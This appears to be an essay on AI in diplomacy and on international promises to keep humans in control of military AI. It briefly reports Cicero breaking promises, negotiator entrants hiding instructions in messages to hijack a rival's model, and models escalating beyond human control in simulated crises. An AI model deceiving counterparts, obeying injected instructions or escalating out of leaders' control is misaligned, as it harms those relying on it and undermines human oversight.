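The best-known early system for AI negotiation is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero had a planning program that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own, and a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. Across 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human players' average and finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

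Later research gave less credit to Cicero's diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, found that Cicero won mainly through better tactics and that people were still better at persuading and deceiving. Other researchers found games in which it broke its promises, although Meta had tried to make it largely honest.

Newer systems don't need such special training. In 2025 researchers published software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including its messages. The same year, a team led from MIT ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Friendly negotiators did best overall, while domineering ones were good at claiming a larger share of what was being divided. Some entrants tried to take control of the other side's model by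 hiding instructions in their messages. A foreign ministry that let a model read a rival's proposals would need protection against such hidden instructions.

These games leave out the hardest part of the fishing dispute, which is that governments want different things and hide how much they want them. In Diplomacy, all the players want control of the board and can see who has it.

In *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter with the same title as Gans's paper, Michael Mazarr (2026) of the American think tank RAND imagines a future in which national governments let models conduct most of their rivalry. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini various strategic scenarios, had them respond to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them. The exercise led him to picture AI agents trading dozens of moves a day in search of small advantages. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation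 could get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves, and human leaders might lose control of the contest.

Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged about ten letters in the most dangerous week of the Cuban missile crisis. At 30 moves a day, each would have had to deal with 210 that week.

Mazarr calls the evidence "anecdotal" because he used only a few models and a fairly small number of scenarios. The pace also depends on what counts as a move. In an experiment, a model can order a fleet to sail and receive the result a moment later, while a real fleet takes days to arrive. Statements, cyberattacks and changes of alert level could perhaps happen dozens of times a day, but most of the actions that make a threat serious could not. A government that received 30 messages in a day could also wait until the next morning to answer them all.

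Mazarr doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely to AI. He worries more that people already let models do tiring and uncertain thinking for them, which he calls "cognitive surrender". A minister answering 30 moves a day would be more tempted to do this than one answering a single letter.

### Signals when messages are cheap

Governments try to infer a rival's intentions partly from how much effort it puts into its messages. A long personal letter from a president used to mean that he and his advisers had spent hours on it. An AI model can now write such a letter in seconds, so its length and care are much weaker evidence of the president's intentions.

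Suppose that 30 per cent of states making a certain threat are serious and the rest are bluffing. If the threat costs nothing to send, the bluffers will all send it too, and anyone who receives it should still put the chance that it is serious at 30 per cent. If the state also has to move a fleet, and only one bluffer in ten is willing to pay for that, the chance rises to:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81 per cent

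As AI makes diplomatic messages easier to produce, governments will probably give more weight to actions that still take effort or involve sacrifice, such as moving troops, releasing prisoners or letting inspectors in. That could be dangerous, because a leader who can't convince a rival with a letter may feel he has to send ships, which can collide or open fire. It could also make diplomacy slower than Mazarr suggests, because these actions take time.

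Instant messaging can also make silence misleading. When a letter took a month to arrive, nobody drew conclusions from a week without a reply. If a rival's AI system usually answers within a minute, a six-hour gap may look like preparation for an attack, even if ministers are only debating their response. Governments could avoid some of these misunderstandings by telling each other how long they normally take to reply to important messages, and by keeping to that time even when they could reply faster.

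Messages that take little effort to send are more useful when both sides want the same thing. If a drone strays across a border by accident, both governments want the accident explained. A fast, accurate translation could then prevent a fight, provided the receiver can tell that the message is real. Forgery is getting easier, which is one reason to send such messages through a channel that both governments have already tested.

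### Promises to keep people in charge

Governments have made several promises about human control of military AI since 2024. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document supported by 61 states, including the United States and Britain but not China. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the Blueprint goes further than the Biden-Xi statement. According to Erskine and Miller, it calls for human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing" such decisions as well as carrying them out. That could cover the use of an AI system to analyse a missile warning.

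Support for such documents has since weakened. At the next summit in the series, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also planned talks on AI for November. The White House statement uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

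In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The promise goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but nobody has said which actions count as major. It is also unclear whether SI means all AI or only the most advanced kind, so the promise may not cover an older missile defence program. Neither government has explained how the promise will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

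The UN General Assembly has moved more slowly but includes almost every state. Its Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, asked states for their views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons. Only North Korea and Russia voted against the draft in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States joined the opponents of a follow-up resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

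That resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the United States didn't attend. Korea.net's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* reports that on 30 October a General Assembly committee adopted a third resolution, with 171 votes in favour, that provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible use of military AI.

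In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep human control of nuclear decisions. Their votes don't show that they have changed their minds, because the resolution covers whole systems of command and communication. A state could want a person to make the final decision but refuse outside demands about the rest.

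| Promise or process | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political statement without inspections |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Military AI in general | Not binding; 61 supporters, without China |
| UN resolutions on military AI, 2024–26 | Military AI beyond autonomous weapons | Third text through committee, with a dialogue planned |
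| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Nuclear command and communication systems | Adopted but not binding; six nuclear-armed states opposed |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | AI-related incidents | Agreed in September |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | "Major military actions" | Announced by Bessent, with no details of how it will work |

Russia and the United States haven't rejected every forum on military AI. All five major nuclear powers, including these two, helped fund a centre on AI and peace that the UN's disarmament research institute opened in the summer of 2026, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

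### The missing subject

Erskine and Miller point out that hardly any of this diplomacy deals with AI advice on whether to go to war. Most negotiations concern weapons and targeting. In November 2026, for example, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The instrument would apply to a drone that picks its own target, but presumably not to a model that a president consults about whether an invasion would succeed.

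Erskine and Miller give several reasons for this gap. Advice doesn't look like a weapon, though it may help start a war. The same model can do civilian work, such as writing a school timetable, and also write a case for war. Cabinets discuss war in secret, and states don't want outsiders to restrict how they decide. Negotiators may also find it hard to regulate something that hasn't clearly happened yet.

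The Blueprint partly fills this gap by mentioning the risks of miscalculation and of making war more likely, and by referring to the UN Charter, which governs when states may use force. But a president who approved a model's recommendation to invade after reading one page probably wouldn't break any of these promises, because a person would have made the decision.

### Why such promises are hard to verify

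Nuclear weapons inspectors can take physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods can't yet resolve disputes between experts, let alone between rival governments.

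Suppose a state promised never to let AI order an attack and offered its software for inspection. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it at the next visit to check that the file was the same. But they couldn't confirm that the command post would use this file in a war, or that no other copy existed. Copying software takes minutes, and satellites can't detect it. An official could also leave the file untouched and change the instructions given to the AI. In simulated crises, a sentence or two has substantially changed a model's choices.

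Telling whether a person really decided is just as hard. An officer who studies the evidence for ten minutes leaves the same signature as one who approves the machine's answer at a glance. A log could record how long each took, but a dishonest government could order its officers to wait ten minutes before approving. Even the American public still doesn't know how long anyone spent reviewing the school at Minab, and a foreign rival would have far less chance of finding out.

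States also have good reasons to keep inspectors away. An adversary that knows exactly how a country authorises a nuclear launch knows what to attack first. The United States might also worry that only its own violations of an agreement would be discovered, because lawsuits, hearings and leaks reveal things about the Pentagon that outsiders don't learn about China's army.

A promise can still work if both sides would want to keep it anyway. This may be true of promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, since few leaders want a machine to decide whether their country survives. In the earlier payoff model, where speed gave only a small advantage, a state would deliberate only if it was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would too, and partial evidence might provide that much confidence. Promises about AI advice are harder to rely on, because a state could benefit from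 breaking one and nobody would notice.

### What states could observe instead

Confidence-building measures, a less ambitious approach from the Cold War, reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation rather than by limiting weapons. For AI, states could look at the conditions in which people make decisions, since they can't see the decisions themselves.

Staffing is one such condition. Suppose a warning centre receives 600 alerts in an eight-hour shift and has two officers on duty. If they divide the alerts between them, they have an average of 96 seconds for each one, so it is hard to believe a claim that they examine every alert carefully. With 20 officers, the average would be 16 minutes. Staffing figures can show that careful review is impossible but not that it happens, because all 20 officers could simply approve whatever the screen recommends. A state could also add staff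 for the day of an inspection visit.

Exercises reveal more because people have to act. Two governments could give their staffs the same invented false alarm, let observers watch, and compare how long each staff took to question it and who had the authority to stop a response. Each government would learn something about its own procedures even if it distrusted what the other showed it. Under existing rules, European states should give 42 days' notice of ordinary exercises with at least 9,000 troops. But the rules exempt exercises that come as a surprise to the troops themselves, and Russia has used this exemption to avoid giving notice. An agreement on AI exercises would need to close such gaps.

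States could also notify each other about automated defences. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. A navy might similarly warn that one of its ships in a certain area can shoot down incoming missiles without human approval, and that aircraft should keep their distance. It wouldn't need to explain the software. Navies would probably accept this for defences that everyone already knows about, but not where the notice would help an attacker.

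The new American-Chinese channel could help after an incident, such as one side's autonomous boat ramming the other's, but only if somebody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments should therefore agree in advance what counts as an incident, name the officials on duty, and test the line regularly. They also need officials who can quickly find out what their own systems did, because otherwise neither side will be able to explain the incident on the first call.

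Rules about visible behaviour are relatively easy to check. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, use common signals and avoid simulated attacks on each other, and they met every year to discuss violations. Each captain could see whether the other had complied. The same approach would suit autonomous ships and aircraft, because compliance would be visible whether a person or a program was steering.

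Governments could agree to wait a set time before going to war, which other countries can check more easily than a promise to deliberate. Members of the League of Nations agreed to submit serious disputes to arbitration or inquiry and not to go to war until three months after the result. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and four days later the League's Council found that Italy had broken this rule. The Council did not need to know how Mussolini had reached his decision. Enforcing the rule was harder, since the League's sanctions left out oil and Italy conquered Ethiopia.

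A modern version could require a much shorter delay, perhaps 48 hours, between a formal warning and any attack on another state's territory, with an exception for self-defence. It wouldn't stop a government that had planned a surprise attack, and governments would argue about what counts as self-defence. But two governments acting mainly out of fear of each other would have two days to talk by phone, consult allies and check the output of their AI systems.
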